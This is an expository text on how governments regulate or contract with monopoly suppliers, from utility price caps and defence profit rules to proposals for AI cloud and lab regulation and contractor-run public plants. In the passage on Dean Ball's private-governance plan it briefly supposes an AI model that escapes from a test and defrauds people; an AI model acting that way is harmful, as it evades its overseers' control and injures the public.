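The capital-heavy plant has a true cost of 102, compared with 88 for the lean plant, so it wastes 14. The company still prefers the capital-heavy plant because it doubles the surplus, while customers pay 20 more. If the regulator allowed only 6 per cent, the company would lose money on each new investment and would build too little. The regulator therefore has to judge the required return almost exactly.

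The newer method is the price cap. The regulator lets the price change each year by inflation minus X, the efficiency gains it expects. Britain applied this to British Telecom when it privatised the company in 1984, with X at 3. If inflation is 3 per cent and X is 2, a price of 100 can rise to 101 the next year whatever happens to the company's costs. If the company finds a saving of 5, it keeps that saving every year until the regulator next reviews the cap, typically after about five years.

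The same rule rewards savings that hurt customers. If the company saves 4 by neglecting maintenance, and the resulting breakdowns cost customers 9, the company gains 4 and society loses 5. In the model of Hart and colleagues, the private owner cuts costs too far for the same reason. Regulators respond with service standards and fines, which work for things they can measure, such as power cuts. Companies also learn that a large saving now may bring a tougher X at the next review, which gives them a reason to hold some savings back.

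### What the regulator does not know

Both methods depend on cost figures from the company. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed the standard theory of this problem in the 1980s. In their model, the regulator can see a job's final cost but cannot tell whether it was low because the job was easy or because the managers worked hard.

Suppose a job costs 60 if it is easy and 66 if it is hard, the two are equally likely, and only the firm knows which it is. The managers can cut either figure by up to 10 through effort. A cut of *e* takes effort worth *e*²/20 to them, so the full cut of 10 takes effort worth 5 and a cut of 5 takes effort worth 1.25.

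| What the government does | Pays if the job is easy | Pays if the job is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which job it is and sets the price accordingly | 55 | 61 | 58 |
| Reimburses whatever the firm spends | 60 | 66 | 63 |
| Offers a single fixed price | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Lets the firm choose between two contracts | 56.25 | 62.25 | 59.25 |

If the government reimburses the firm's costs, managers have no reason to make an effort, and the government pays the full 60 for the easy job or 66 for the hard one. A single fixed price gets full effort, but it has to be at least 61 or the firm would refuse the hard job. At 61, the firm makes a profit of 6 on the easy job.

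The last row combines the two. The firm can take a fixed price of 56.25 or have its costs reimbursed, plus a fee of 1.25, if they do not exceed 61. With a hard job it would lose 4.75 on the fixed price, so it takes reimbursement and cuts its costs by 5. With an easy job it does equally well from either option, so it can accept the fixed price and make the full cut. The government still pays 1.25 more on average than it would if it knew whether the job was hard or easy, and Laffont and Tirole proved that some loss of this kind always remains. A public owner would face the same kind of loss if its plant managers knew more than the minister.

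### Limits on defence profits

Defence ministries usually regulate a supplier's prices contract by contract rather than across its whole business. The form of the contract determines who bears the difference when the work costs more or less than expected. In the following table, both sides expect the work to cost 100 and agree a profit of 10.

| Contract | Profit if the cost is 90 | Profit if the cost is 110 |
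|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 110 | 20 | 0 |
| Target cost, with differences shared equally | 15 | 5 |
| Cost plus a fixed fee of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost plus 10 per cent of actual cost | 9 | 11 |

A contractor on the last type earns more by spending more, and American law now forbids such contracts. Earlier profit limits had a similar flaw. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 capped profits on warships and naval aircraft at 10 per cent of the contract price. A yard with costs of 90 could charge 100 and keep 10. If it let its costs double, it could charge 200 and keep 20. The Act therefore gave contractors a motive to pad their overheads, which the Nye Committee's majority suspected them of doing.

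During the Second World War, Congress tried judging profits afterwards. Under the Renegotiation Act of 1942, officials reviewed a company's war business as a whole and took back any profit they considered excessive. They recovered roughly $10 billion, although the Treasury would have collected most of that through wartime taxes anyway. Renegotiation suits a war, when nobody can estimate the cost of a new tank or how making ten thousand of them will affect that cost. It also turns a fixed price into something closer to cost reimbursement, because a firm that cuts its costs sharply may have to hand back the saving. Congress let the system lapse in the late 1970s.

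Since 1962 the main American safeguard against overcharging has been disclosure. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act, a firm that negotiates a contract above a set value without competition must hand over its cost data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If they are not, the government can reclaim the overcharge. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks the figures, estimated that its audits returned $7.50 for every dollar it spent on them in fiscal year 2025, according to the consultancy HKA. The Act does not apply to commercial products.

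### The TransDigm audits

In 2019 the Department of Defense's inspector general showed what can happen below the threshold. The review covered TransDigm, an American company that buys makers of aircraft parts, many of which have no competitor. The inspector general's staff examined 47 spare parts that the Pentagon had bought from TransDigm for $29.7 million, on 113 contracts between January 2015 and January 2017. They obtained the company's costs and treated any profit above 15 per cent as excessive. TransDigm's profit exceeded that level on 46 of the 47 parts, ranging from 17 per cent to 4,451 per cent. The excess came to $16.1 million, more than half of what the Pentagon had paid.

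The contracting officers had followed the rules. Most of the contracts fell below the disclosure threshold, then about $750,000, so the officers could request cost data but not require it. TransDigm refused most of the requests. The officers instead compared each price with what the Pentagon had paid before, which is weak evidence that a price is fair if the earlier price was also too high.

TransDigm refunded the $16.1 million. A second audit, published in December 2021, covered 107 parts on 153 contracts and found excess profit on 105 of the parts, worth at least $20.8 million. TransDigm disputed the auditors' 15 per cent standard, which is a matter of judgement. A firm that designs a part at its own expense needs a higher margin on sales to recover the money, but no plausible allowance for that would explain a margin of thousands of per cent. The auditors did not choose the parts at random,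 so the figures do not show how common such prices are across the Pentagon's purchases.

The audits are evidence both for and against regulation. Officials who had no power to see the company's costs overpaid by millions, and the company returned money after other officials saw those costs. Even so, Congress has since raised the contract value above which suppliers must generally disclose their costs, to $2 million in 2018 and higher after that.

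### Britain's single-source regime

Britain has gone further than the United States in writing a price formula into law. A 2011 review had found that its arrangements for non-competitive contracts, which dated from the 1960s, did little to challenge costs or reward efficiency. The *Defence Reform Act* (2014) replaced them and created a regulator, the Single Source Regulations Office (SSRO). By March 2026 the regime covered 798 contracts with an estimated price of £140.1 billion, according to the SSRO's *Annual qualifying defence contract statistics* (2026). Under the default method:

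*Price = allowable costs + (contract profit rate × allowable costs)*

A cost is allowable if it is appropriate, attributable to the contract and reasonable in the circumstances. The ministry and the supplier reach the profit rate in four steps, of which this is an invented example for a contract with estimated costs of £100 million:

| Step | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Baseline profit rate for 2026/27 | 9.10 |
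| Adjustment for the supplier's financial risk | +1.00 |
| Incentive for good performance | +1.00 |
| Return on the capital that the supplier employs | +1.40 |
| Contract profit rate | 12.50 |

The price is then £112.5 million. On a firm-price contract, in which the price stays the same whatever the work costs, a supplier that spends only £95 million also keeps the £5 million it saved.

If the two sides disagree about a cost or an adjustment, either can ask the SSRO for a determination that binds both. The SSRO can therefore fill gaps in the contract as an owner would, but only on price; it cannot redesign a submarine or replace a manager.

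The SSRO works out the baseline rate each year from the profits of comparable companies, so that a supplier without rivals earns about what firms elsewhere earn. The rate fell from 10.6 per cent in 2014/15 to 7.46 per cent in 2017/18. The SSRO's *2026 contract profit rate assessment* (2026) puts it at 9.10 per cent, up from 8.56 per cent a year earlier. For companies that the government wholly owns, the rate is zero if both sides agree.

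This formula bases profit mostly on costs and only slightly on capital. A supplier that persuades the ministry to accept an extra £1 million of estimated costs gains about £91,000 of profit at the baseline rate, and also keeps whatever it does not spend. The formula therefore rewards high estimates, much as American utility regulation rewards large plants, and only scrutiny of costs holds the estimates down.

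The savings on record are modest and uncertain. In *Improving value for money in non-competitive procurement of defence equipment* (2017), the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported the ministry's estimate that the rules had cut prices by £313 million on 79 contracts, or 3.9 per cent of their value. Of this, £154 million came from costs that officials had struck out, and most of the rest came from lower profit rates. The ministry was aiming for £1.7 billion in savings over ten years. By the time of the report it had recorded only about £3 million as achieved, because most of the contracts still had years to run.

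Later figures look better but are hard to interpret. On 248 completed contracts, the final price was 5 per cent below the last agreed estimate. Costs were £1.08 billion lower than expected and profits £68 million higher, so the ministry kept nearly all of the saving. The suppliers may have become more efficient, started with estimates that were too high, or done less work than planned, and the totals cannot separate these explanations.

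The SSRO itself is cheap, with a grant of £6.76 million in 2025/26, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026). Its main weakness is a lack of information. Suppliers sent in only 66 per cent of their reports on time that year, against a target of 75 per cent. In its *Review of the Single Source Regulatory Framework* (2026), the SSRO complained that it could get little beyond the standard reports and asked for the power to demand more, as other British regulators can. The ministry does not use all the data it already receives. It had reviewed 53 per cent of the 2024/25 supplier reports in the regulator's database, and the SSRO has found that the ministry was checking only about a quarter of the data in contract reports.

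The regime has not guaranteed good performance either. In May 2026 the defence industry minister, Luke Pollard (2026), told Parliament that 47 of 49 major programmes had been late and over budget when his government took office. Some of those contracts were awarded competitively, so the price formula does not explain all the delays and overspending. But the formula dealt mainly with what suppliers could charge, and much less with whether they delivered. At most about a fifth of contracts carried any performance incentive.

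Pollard's remedy was to raise the maximum incentive from 2 to 10 percentage points and to lower the starting profit on low-risk work. On £100 million of costs, a supplier could then earn up to £10 million, rather than £2 million, for early delivery or higher productivity. He wanted to copy the pressure that competition creates. The SSRO replied that the ministry might pay extra for results it would have got anyway. The SSRO had seen officials grant higher profits for risk with little evidence that the supplier was taking any. A bonus works only if officials can tell an exceptional delivery date from an ordinary one, but the supplier knows better than they do how early it could deliver.

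Pollard also announced that the regime would apply only to contracts worth £25 million or more, instead of £5 million, to spare small firms the paperwork. The SSRO calculated that a £25 million threshold would have left out 58 per cent of the active main contracts but only 2.4 per cent of their value. Small and medium-sized firms held 4 per cent of all the contracts the regime had covered, so most of the firms that benefit will be large. However, the burden may have deterred small firms that are missing from these figures. TransDigm's contracts with the Pentagon averaged about $263,000, which suggests that a monopolist's margins can be widest on contracts too small to attract attention.

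### Utility rules for AI

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have made the fullest proposal for treating AI as a regulated industry. They sketched it in a policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and developed it in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud layer, where developers rent the computers that train and run their models. Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that apply before harm occurs, because antitrust cases come afterwards and may be too late.

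A duty to serve would oblige a cloud company, and perhaps a frontier lab, to accept any customer on its published terms. The law would need exceptions so that a lab could refuse, for example, people trying to build a biological weapon. It would also need a rule for when there are too few chips to serve every customer.

Equal terms would mean one public price list, with no private discounts for favoured customers. A ban on self-preference would also require the company's own divisions to queue and pay like everyone else. Google, for example, rents computers to outside developers and also makes the Gemini models. Under the ban, it could not move Gemini to the front of the queue when chips ran short.

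Equal prices do not protect rivals if the price is too high. Suppose an hour of computing costs a cloud company 60 to provide, and it charges everyone 100, including its own model division. The extra 40 that the division pays stays within the group, but for a rival lab it is a real expense. Regulators would therefore have to set the price as well, or remove the conflict of interest by separating the cloud and model businesses.

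Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation where a company dominates. Under the Hepburn Act of 1906, Congress stopped American railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that a railway with its own coal mine could not squeeze out other mines. The equivalent for AI would force Google to choose between its cloud business and Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft would face the same kind of choice. Inspectors can easily see whether a company owns both businesses, but would find it much harder to tell whether thousands of daily decisions about chips and prices were neutral. However, a company that is split up loses whatever it gained from designing the two together.

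Sitaraman and Alex Pascal applied the same rules to defence in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), which also calls for publicly owned computing and models. They worried that a contractor might withhold a critical service because its leaders disagreed with government policy. Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, replied in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that he knew of no large technology firm that had done so. The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses seems to weaken his reply. A duty to serve would settle such a dispute only if the law also specified which uses a supplier may refuse.

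Lockwood's other objections are stronger. He argues that a water company cannot leave the place it serves, whereas AI companies compete worldwide and could move to a country without such rules. A government can still regulate what they sell within its borders, but their research may move abroad. He also finds it odd to call an industry a monopoly when its firms compete fiercely and have no clear route to profit. Sitaraman has since noted, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, that the small Chinese firm DeepSeek matched or beat American models with a fraction of the resources. That weakens the case for regulating models more than the case for regulating the computers they run on.

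### The capital base of a frontier lab

Narechania and Sitaraman answer the objection that AI moves too fast for regulation by pointing out that the industry's structure changes slowly even when its products change quickly. This is a fair reply for rules on access and separation, but it helps less with setting prices, because the standard formula assumes that the company owns long-lasting assets.

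Suppose a company spends 1,000 on an asset, writes it off evenly over its life and then replaces it with another at the same price. On average 500 remains to be written off, so an allowed return of 10 per cent is worth 50 a year, however long the asset lasts.

| Asset | Assumed life | Yearly depreciation | Yearly return | Return as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 30 years | 33 | 50 | 60 per cent |
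| AI chips | 5 years | 200 | 50 | 20 per cent |
| Frontier model | 6 months | 2,000 | 50 | 2 per cent |

The regulator of a power station mainly decides what return to allow, but with a model the return hardly matters, because almost the whole bill is the 2,000 spent each year on training new models. The regulator would have to decide whether each training run was worth the money, how much to allow for failed runs, and whether a bigger model was necessary. If it accepted whatever the lab spent, it would be running a cost-plus contract on behalf of every customer. If it questioned the spending, it would need engineers as good as the lab's.

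It would also have to guess how long a model will stay in use. If the regulator wrote the 1,000 off over three years and a better model appeared after six months, the lab would have recovered 167. Either customers would go on paying for a model that nobody used, or the lab would lose the remaining 833 and hesitate to train the next one.

A price cap does not depend on the capital base, but it needs a reliable X. Suppose the regulator expects the cost of a service to halve in a year and cuts the price from 100 to 50. If the cost falls from 100 to 20, the lab makes 30 on each sale. If it falls only to 70, the lab loses 20 on each sale and may have to close. A lab could also meet the cap by quietly serving a smaller, cheaper model under the same name. This is the same problem as the neglected maintenance in the earlier example, but customers have more trouble noticing it.

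Cloud computing fits the formula better. Its buildings and power connections last for decades, its chips last for years, and an hour on a given chip is a unit a regulator can define and price.

A government that only wanted a fair price for its own purchases could try the British method and pay a lab its allowable costs plus a set profit. It would then have to decide how much of a model's training cost to attribute to the contract. If a lab spends 2,000 on models and the government accounts for 1 per cent of their use, the government's share by usage is 20. The lab could argue for far more if the government needed the most capable model and most other customers would have accepted a cheaper one. In the United States, the Pentagon would usually have no right to the cost figures, because the Truth in Negotiations Act exempts commercial products and the labs sell their models commercially.

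## The case for competition and ordinary contracts

American law exempts commercial products from cost disclosure on the theory that competition already keeps their prices down. Some economists and free-market think tanks would extend this reasoning to nearly everything a government buys. They think a government should buy under ordinary contracts and, where only one firm can fill an order, find or create a second supplier. They oppose both public ownership and utility regulation because these put officials in charge of a company's decisions.

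### Captured regulators and rescued companies

In 1971 the University of Chicago economist George Stigler attacked the belief that governments regulate industries to protect the public. He argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. When a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, this is now usually called "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his 1971 article.

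A company can capture its regulator without bribery. Suppose a rule that keeps newcomers out of a market costs each of 20 million customers $2 a year. Few customers would spend an afternoon fighting it to save $2. The protected company gains $40 million a year and can afford full-time lobbyists, so the regulator hears mostly from the company.

A regulator also depends on the company for the service. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who warned, also in 1971, that a commission responsible for keeping a service going comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing suppliers. In the late 1970s President Carter appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that only abolishing the board would end its capture, and he worked with Congress to dismantle it.

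Airlines were ready to compete once the board stopped preventing them, but a country with a single submarine yard has no rival yards, and abolishing the yard's regulator would let it charge more. Stigler's theory is also too sweeping. An essay on ProMarket, a site run by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can do good overall and still protect large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective, for example, is a far heavier burden for a small innovator than for an established company. Britain's defence price regulator also fits Stigler's theory poorly, because it has asked for more power over suppliers, which a captured regulator would be unlikely to do.

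Public ownership raises a different problem, because governments rarely let their own factories go bankrupt. If the treasury covers every loss, managers have little to fear from losing money. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. An owner who answers to voters may also keep loss-making plants open. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, write in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* that General Motors and Chrysler faced political lobbying over plant and dealership closures after the US government took shares in both during the 2008–09 bailout.

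But those companies were private when they failed. Congress also rescued Lockheed with loan guarantees in 1971. Governments bail out companies they cannot do without, whoever owns them. This helps the case for competition, since a government can let a supplier fail only if it has another.

### Auctioning a monopoly

In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), Harold Demsetz argued that a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more, does not necessarily need a regulator or a public owner, as economists had long assumed. Suppose one water network costs a town 100 a year and two would cost 160. The town should have one network, but it can choose the operator by auction. If several companies could run the network for about 100, they will underbid one another until the price is close to 100. The winner will have no competitors, but it cannot charge a monopoly price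 because its contract fixes the price.

Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, replied that the auction only postpones the problem. Bids are easy to compare on price but hard to compare on quality and reliability. The operator must lay pipes or cables that are useless elsewhere, so it will want a contract lasting many years, and no one can foresee what will happen in that time. The town will then need audits, price adjustments and a way to settle disputes, an arrangement much like regulation. When the contract expires, the incumbent has an advantage over its challengers because it already has the network and the experience.

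Williamson's example was Oakland, California, which in 1970 offered a 15-year cable television franchise to the company with the lowest monthly fee for basic service. Crocker and Masten (1996) report in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* that this simple criterion encouraged misleading bids, and that the city and the company disputed price, quality and delays. The city could terminate the contract, but it was unable or unwilling to take over the company's assets and pass them to someone else, so it had to choose between regulating the company and accepting a monopoly.

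Later research supported auctions more. Robin Prager studied 92 Massachusetts communities and judged their experience "quite favorable". Mark Zupan found that cable prices were lower where more companies had bid. Only 7 of 3,516 American cable communities failed to renew with the incumbent, as Williamson would have predicted. Yet when Zupan compared 59 renewals with 66 new franchises, only two of the six terms he examined differed significantly, so incumbents did not get much better deals. He attributed this partly to penalty clauses and operators' concern for their reputations, and partly to the possibility that a city might run the system itself. The threat of public ownership may therefore help private contracts work.

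In Prager's survey of 221 communities nationwide, more than a fifth reported problems such as serious disputes, construction delays or mediocre service. Crocker and Masten point out that neither researcher could compare the auctions with regulation of the same service. A rough comparison comes from the nineteenth century, when American cities bought gas, water and street railway services through franchise contracts lasting 20 to 50 years. The cities struggled to specify and enforce these contracts, tried more detailed ones, and then moved to looser ones administered by council committees or arbitrators. The states' move to regulatory commissions in the early 1900s was therefore a smaller change than it looked.

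### How the Air Force created a second engine maker

Demsetz's auction needs several capable bidders. A government that has only one can pay a second firm to enter, which is called second sourcing. This costs less if the newcomer copies the existing design, as Pratt & Whitney did in the mid-1980s when the US Navy hired it to build General Electric's F404 engine. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), the Navy got a somewhat more responsive supplier, but the two firms did not compete to design a better engine.

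The Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative to Pratt & Whitney's fighter engine, and also backed an improved version of Pratt & Whitney's own. Pratt & Whitney was then the only maker of engines for the F-14 and F-15, and it had a reputation for rising costs and slow responses to complaints. Reliability mattered even more for the F-16, which has a single engine.

Pratt & Whitney and General Electric both altered selected parts of engines they already had, which kept technical risk low. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan 1993) lists this low risk among the four main reasons for the programmes' success. The competition began in 1983. In February 1984 the Air Force announced that it would split its orders, and for fiscal year 1985 it chose General Electric for the F-16 and Pratt & Whitney for the F-15. For about a decade the companies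 competed every year for the larger share.

Buying from two suppliers cost more at first. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that splitting the order was more expensive than giving all of it to either company. The Air Force thought the other benefits justified the extra cost, and General Electric had offered better warranty terms for a split order.

Air Force records show that over the first four years, acquisition cost nearly 30 per cent less than the programme's baseline estimate, operation and support about 16 per cent less, and the whole life cycle about 21 per cent less. These savings are measured against a forecast, however, and nobody can know what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a rival. The Air Force expected to save $3 billion over 20 years, but Rodriguez, in *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, considers that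 figure hard to confirm.

The gain in reliability is less disputed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009) says that reliability was the main goal and that the Air Force achieved it. But competition cannot explain all of the gain, because the Air Force had also paid for the improvements.

### Too few orders for two production lines

The same argument arose over the F-35 fighter's engine. Pratt & Whitney had the contract, but in 1996 Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop an alternative, which General Electric and Rolls-Royce designed. In 2007 the GAO estimated that buying and supporting only Pratt & Whitney's engine would cost a further $53.4 billion, and it also estimated the added cost of a second engine.

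| Added cost, in billions of 2002 dollars | Orders split 50/50 | Orders split 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Development of the second engine | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Higher production cost, as each firm builds fewer engines | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Spares, training and depots | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Total | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Saving needed to break even | 12.3 per cent | 10.3 per cent |

The largest cost comes from splitting the order, because workers and managers get faster with every engine they build and each firm would build fewer. The $4.5 billion is about 8 per cent of the total, but the break-even saving is a higher percentage because the government pays early and saves over decades. The GAO also assumed no savings on development or on the first five production lots.

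The GAO thought the F-16 experience made it reasonable to expect savings of this size. Two other official reviews disagreed. The Pentagon's cost analysts put the break-even point at 25 per cent, and the Institute for Defense Analyses put it at 40 per cent if the firms competed only on procurement. Most of the money goes on maintaining the engines and only $17.6 billion on building them, so a competition that excluded maintenance would have to recover the same added cost from a much smaller sum. *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition*, by Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues, adds that competition between rival designs is harder to assess in advance than competition between two firms making the same design.

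The Pentagon repeatedly tried to cancel the F136, the alternate engine for the Joint Strike Fighter, but Congress kept funding it. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine* records the third such round, when Congress provided $465 million for fiscal year 2009. The programme ended in 2011. Pratt & Whitney had lobbied hard against competition, but it later filed two protests when the Air Force chose General Electric as the only engine supplier for the new F-15EX, according to Aviation Week's *Possible New 'Engine War' Recasts Pratt As Champion Of Competition*.

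A hypothetical example shows why volume matters. Suppose a second production line costs $1.5 billion to set up, splitting the work raises the cost of each unit by 10 per cent, and competition then cuts the price by 20 per cent. A programme that would cost $*P* billion with one supplier would cost 1.5 + (1.1 × 0.8 × *P*), or 1.5 + 0.88*P*, billion dollars with two.

| Cost with one supplier ($ billion) | Cost with two | Gain or loss from the second |
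|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36.7 | Gain of 3.3 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | None |
| 4 | 5.0 | Loss of 1.0 |

The argument for competition is weakest for products at the bottom of this table. The F-35 order was for 2,443 engines for American aircraft alone, yet experts disagreed about whether it would support two makers. A navy that buys one or two submarines a year has far less work to divide between builders. Civilian customers can make up the volume, as commercial satellite launches did for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, but nuclear submarines have no civilian buyers. The government can have designs compete before it chooses a builder, or insist on owning the drawings so that other firms can bid for repairs. Beyond that, it must either pay for a second production line that will never cover its costs or deal with a single supplier.

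### What the defence mergers changed

The mergers of the 1990s help to show how badly a government fares with fewer suppliers. Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, studied about 4.3 million Pentagon contract actions from 1985 to 2001, grouped into 97 product markets. They focused on the four largest mergers: Northrop with Grumman, Lockheed with Martin Marietta, Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon with the defence businesses of Hughes and Texas Instruments.

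Carril and Duggan relied on the fact that each merger affected some markets far more than others. If both partners sold missiles, the merger removed a competitor from that market, but it did not change competition in markets where only one of them did business. The researchers used the firms' market shares before each merger to calculate how much it should have raised concentration in each market, then checked whether contracts changed more where the predicted rise was larger. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, since a firm might win more contracts because it had found a better way to make something.

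Carril and Duggan measured concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. When two firms with 10 per cent each merge, this index rises by 0.02, because 0.2² is 0.04 and the two separate squares add up to 0.02. Carril and Duggan estimate that such a merger raises the share of money awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by 7 percentage points and the share spent through cost-plus contracts by 5 points. They ran the same test on the proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the government blocked, and the results supported their conclusion that the completed mergers caused the changes.

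Costs did not rise noticeably. Spending in the markets most affected by the mergers fell relative to other markets, and large weapons programmes run by merged firms became no more expensive than those run by other firms. Carril and Duggan conclude that the government's power as the main buyer, and often the only one, kept the firms from using their stronger position. Contractors that overcharge also have to deal with the same customer on later contracts.

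The result gives advocates of ordinary contracts some support, because the Pentagon seems to have held prices down without owning or regulating the merged firms. But it also weakens their claim that rivalry keeps prices low. The contract data do not show how many units the Pentagon bought, so lower spending may partly reflect smaller orders. The shift to cost-plus contracts is also a concern, because the harm might appear only after the study ends in 2001.

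### Competition and private rules for AI

Opponents of state control over AI rely on these older arguments and add that officials cannot know which companies will succeed. Thierer expects that if officials decided which labs to support, companies would compete for political favour instead of customers. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) compare AI today with the internet in 1996, and ask what would have happened if Washington had invested in Yahoo or MySpace as its chosen champion. Like Schneier and Sanders, they expect a government with shares in a lab to favour it.

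David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, warned in June 2026 that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He predicted that a government AI would "curate reality", rewriting history and enforcing political conformity. Some companies may welcome the fusion. OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the government might acquire shares in AI companies, the kind of approach Stigler's theory would predict.

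However, a government can control a lab without owning any of it. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access to them for all users. Huddleston and DeHaven therefore want Congress to limit how agencies use export controls, purchasing and informal pressure. They also say the government could have cancelled the contract and bought from someone else when Anthropic would not change its product to suit the Pentagon, but this option depends on how many labs can do the same job.

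The fullest alternative to a government regulator comes from Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to set and check safety standards. A lab could choose to join one. If the body certified that the lab met a high standard of care, nobody could sue the lab over harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

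Ball's worry about capture differs from Stigler's. Ball thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out rivals, and he expects more trouble from the professions that AI threatens. Lawyers or doctors, for instance, might persuade a central regulator to require that a licensed human check an AI's work. Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator, noting that the agency that enforces chip export controls is short of money and runs on outdated computer systems.

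Ball's plan keeps a good deal of public oversight. The government authorises and supervises the private bodies that certify labs. Civil rights and consumer protection laws still apply, and victims could still sue a lab whose model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. Labs that do not opt in remain exposed to ordinary lawsuits. Ball also wants to encourage labs to let the government test models for national security risks before release.

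Competition between certifiers could lower standards, because a lab may prefer the least demanding one. Ball includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom", but they rely on the government to notice a lax certifier, which takes some of the expertise he doubts it can acquire. He justifies the protection from lawsuits by comparing AI with electricity and telephone networks, whose owners are not liable when customers misuse them. He acknowledges that many such industries are also among the most heavily regulated in America.

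Certification deals with safety. It does not set prices or oblige a lab to sell. If a government thought a lab was overcharging it, or wanted a use the lab refused to allow, it could rely only on its contract and the lab's competitors.

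## Mixed forms: contractor-run public plants, government shareholdings and public alternatives

Owning a company combines title to the plant, a claim on the profits, a veto over major decisions and control of the daily work. A government that wants more than a contract but less than a takeover can acquire some of these rights and leave the rest in private hands.

| Form | Who owns the plant | Who gets the profit | Who holds a veto | Who runs it |
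|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plant | State | Contractor gets only a fee | State | Contractor |
| British golden share in BAE Systems | Company | Shareholders | State, on listed matters | Company |
| Golden share in US Steel | Company | Nippon Steel | US president, on listed matters | Company |
| US stake in Intel | Company | State about 10 per cent, other shareholders the rest | No special veto | Company |
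| Sanders bill for AI companies | Company | State half, other shareholders half | State, through half the votes | Company, under a mixed board |
| Public AI model | Public body | Usually nobody | Public body | Public body |

### Public plants under private managers

During the Second World War the United States needed factories that most investors would not finance, because they expected the orders to end with the war. A federal body, the Defense Plant Corporation, paid for some 2,300 projects. It typically kept ownership of the plant, leased it to a manufacturer for a token rent, and gave the manufacturer the first option to buy it later. The Army also built ammunition factories and paid companies a fee to run them.

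This arrangement reduces hold-up on both sides. The company sinks no money into a specialised plant, so it has no such investment for the government to exploit later. The government can change the operator without building another factory. In the earlier example, replacing the supplier cost 30, and the two sides settled on a price of 75. If the state owned the plant and could bring in a new operator for 5, the price would be 62.50.

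Synthetic rubber was the largest test of contractor-run public plants in a new industry. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off about nine-tenths of America's natural rubber in early 1942. The government built 51 plants and had rubber, oil and chemical companies run them. The companies pooled their patents and used a common recipe. American output of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. Public ownership made the pooling easier, but the government was also willing to pay almost any price, so the plants' success is weak evidence of their efficiency.

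The government sold the rubber plants to private companies in 1955. Such sales are a weak point of the arrangement, because the operator is often the only serious buyer. The government spent about $200 million on a steelworks at Geneva, Utah, which US Steel built and ran. In 1946 US Steel bought it for $47.5 million.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also relied on contractors. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Nye Committee had earlier questioned DuPont's executives about their profits from the First World War. When General Electric replaced DuPont in 1946, the government kept ownership of the reactors.

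In 1949 President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to run Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineered nuclear devices into usable weapons. AT&T did so without profit or fee until 1993. In the model of Hart and colleagues, a private owner cuts quality too far because she keeps the savings. AT&T kept none, so it had no financial reason to cut quality or to economise. It still had reason to do the work well, because it had a reputation to protect and the government could replace it.

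Four months before Truman's request, the Justice Department had sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. AT&T's president raised the lawsuit in his reply to Truman, and the Pentagon later urged the Justice Department to hold back on the case. The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric. Nobody can show that AT&T got this result by running Sandia, but a contractor that takes no fee may still expect something in return.

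Contractors now run 16 of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. When Martin Marietta took over Sandia in 1993, most of the staff moved to the new employer. A contractor-run AI lab would also need most of its staff to stay when the contract changed hands. The state could own the computers and the trained models, but it could not stop researchers from resigning.

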